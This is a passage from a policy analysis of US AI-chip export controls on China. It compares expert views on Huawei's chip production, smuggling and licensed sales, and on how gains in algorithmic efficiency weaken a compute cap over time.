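Experts who disagree about how long American control over AI computing power will last often have different uses of that control in mind. McGuire's and Epoch AI's arguments are about denying computing power to China. McGuire thinks American control will last, and calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. He also notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind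 Nvidia's through 2030.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett is concerned with the spread of dangerous models. Baker and colleagues similarly consider it "likely unviable" to prevent violations indefinitely at a fixed amount of compute or a fixed capability. They would use verification to give governments time to prepare defences. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production to stay concentrated enough to monitor for some years, but the search for hidden sites to fail sooner as the threshold falls. These views are all compatible with McGuire's.

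Jensen Huang contradicts him. Blablová and Rahman report that Huang said of China, "We're very, very close", but production estimates don't support his claim.

Huang and some other critics also argue that export controls are self-defeating because they drive China to build its own chip industry. China wanted one before the controls of October 2022. Its 2017 national AI plan listed hardware as a weak point in its effort to lead the field by 2030, and the government has since put large sums into chipmaking. Huawei's first Ascend 910 dates from 2019, the year Washington put the company on its trade blacklist. So the 2022 controls did not create the ambition, but they could have made it more urgent.

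Blablová and Rahman's data show that China's best chip did most of its catching up with foreign rivals before the 2022 controls. This suggests that the controls did not speed up progress in chip design. At 16 bits, Huawei's 910B of 2022 had 38% of the H100's speed, up from about a tenth for the best Chinese chip in 2018. The 910C of 2024 had only 34% of the B200's speed. Biren, a Chinese start-up, also designed a chip in 2022 that was slightly faster than the H100 on paper, but it relied on TSMC to make the chip and could not produce it in large numbers.

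The critics have a better case that American controls increased demand for Chinese chips. More than 90% of 130 language models that Chinese developers released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware, and the first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. Developers had little reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could easily buy Nvidia's chips. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and H200 have since also pushed developers toward Chinese chips, so American controls are not the only cause.

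Demand for domestic chips has not yet made up for the production China lost to the controls. Without the limits on HBM, Huawei might have made about 4 million H100e in 2026 instead of 880,000. At growth of 2–3.5× a year, closing that gap would take one to two years. China would come out ahead only if the controls brought forward its independent production by more than that. This may happen in the 2030s if its new lithography machines and memory factories work well, but the evidence so far suggests that the controls have slowed China down.

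This comparison still leaves out a drawback of enforcement. Many of the 4 million would have contained foreign memory, which Washington could later have threatened to cut off.

### The inputs that matter most

Smuggling and licensed sales matter more for denying China computing power than Huawei's factories do. In 2025 smugglers took about 4% of the compute the world added. If they kept taking that share as world production grew, China would have about 8% of America's compute in 2028 instead of about 4%. The imports in McGuire's scenario, 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, would have had nearly as large an effect. Doubling all Chinese chip production in 2027 and 2028 would add less than two percentage points to China's 2028 figure.

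China's relative position in 2030 also depends on how fast the world adds compute. If the world's new compute grew only 1.5× a year from 2027 while China still met its optimistic targets, China could have up to 13% of the American total. A sharp fall in American investment would therefore help China more than any breakthrough at Huawei that Epoch AI considers plausible.

For an inventory, the largest unknown is how many owners would declare their chips, and no estimate of past smuggling can show that.

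The cap depends most on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The number of chips a violator needs after two years differs 28-fold between gains of 3× and 16× a year, compared with about sixfold for the range of smuggled chips and threefold for utilisation. After four years, the difference from efficiency grows to 800-fold. The compute needed for a dangerous system today is just as uncertain, but an error there has less effect on how fast the cap weakens. If the true figure were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the cap would last about two years longer at 3× a year and less than one year longer at 16×.
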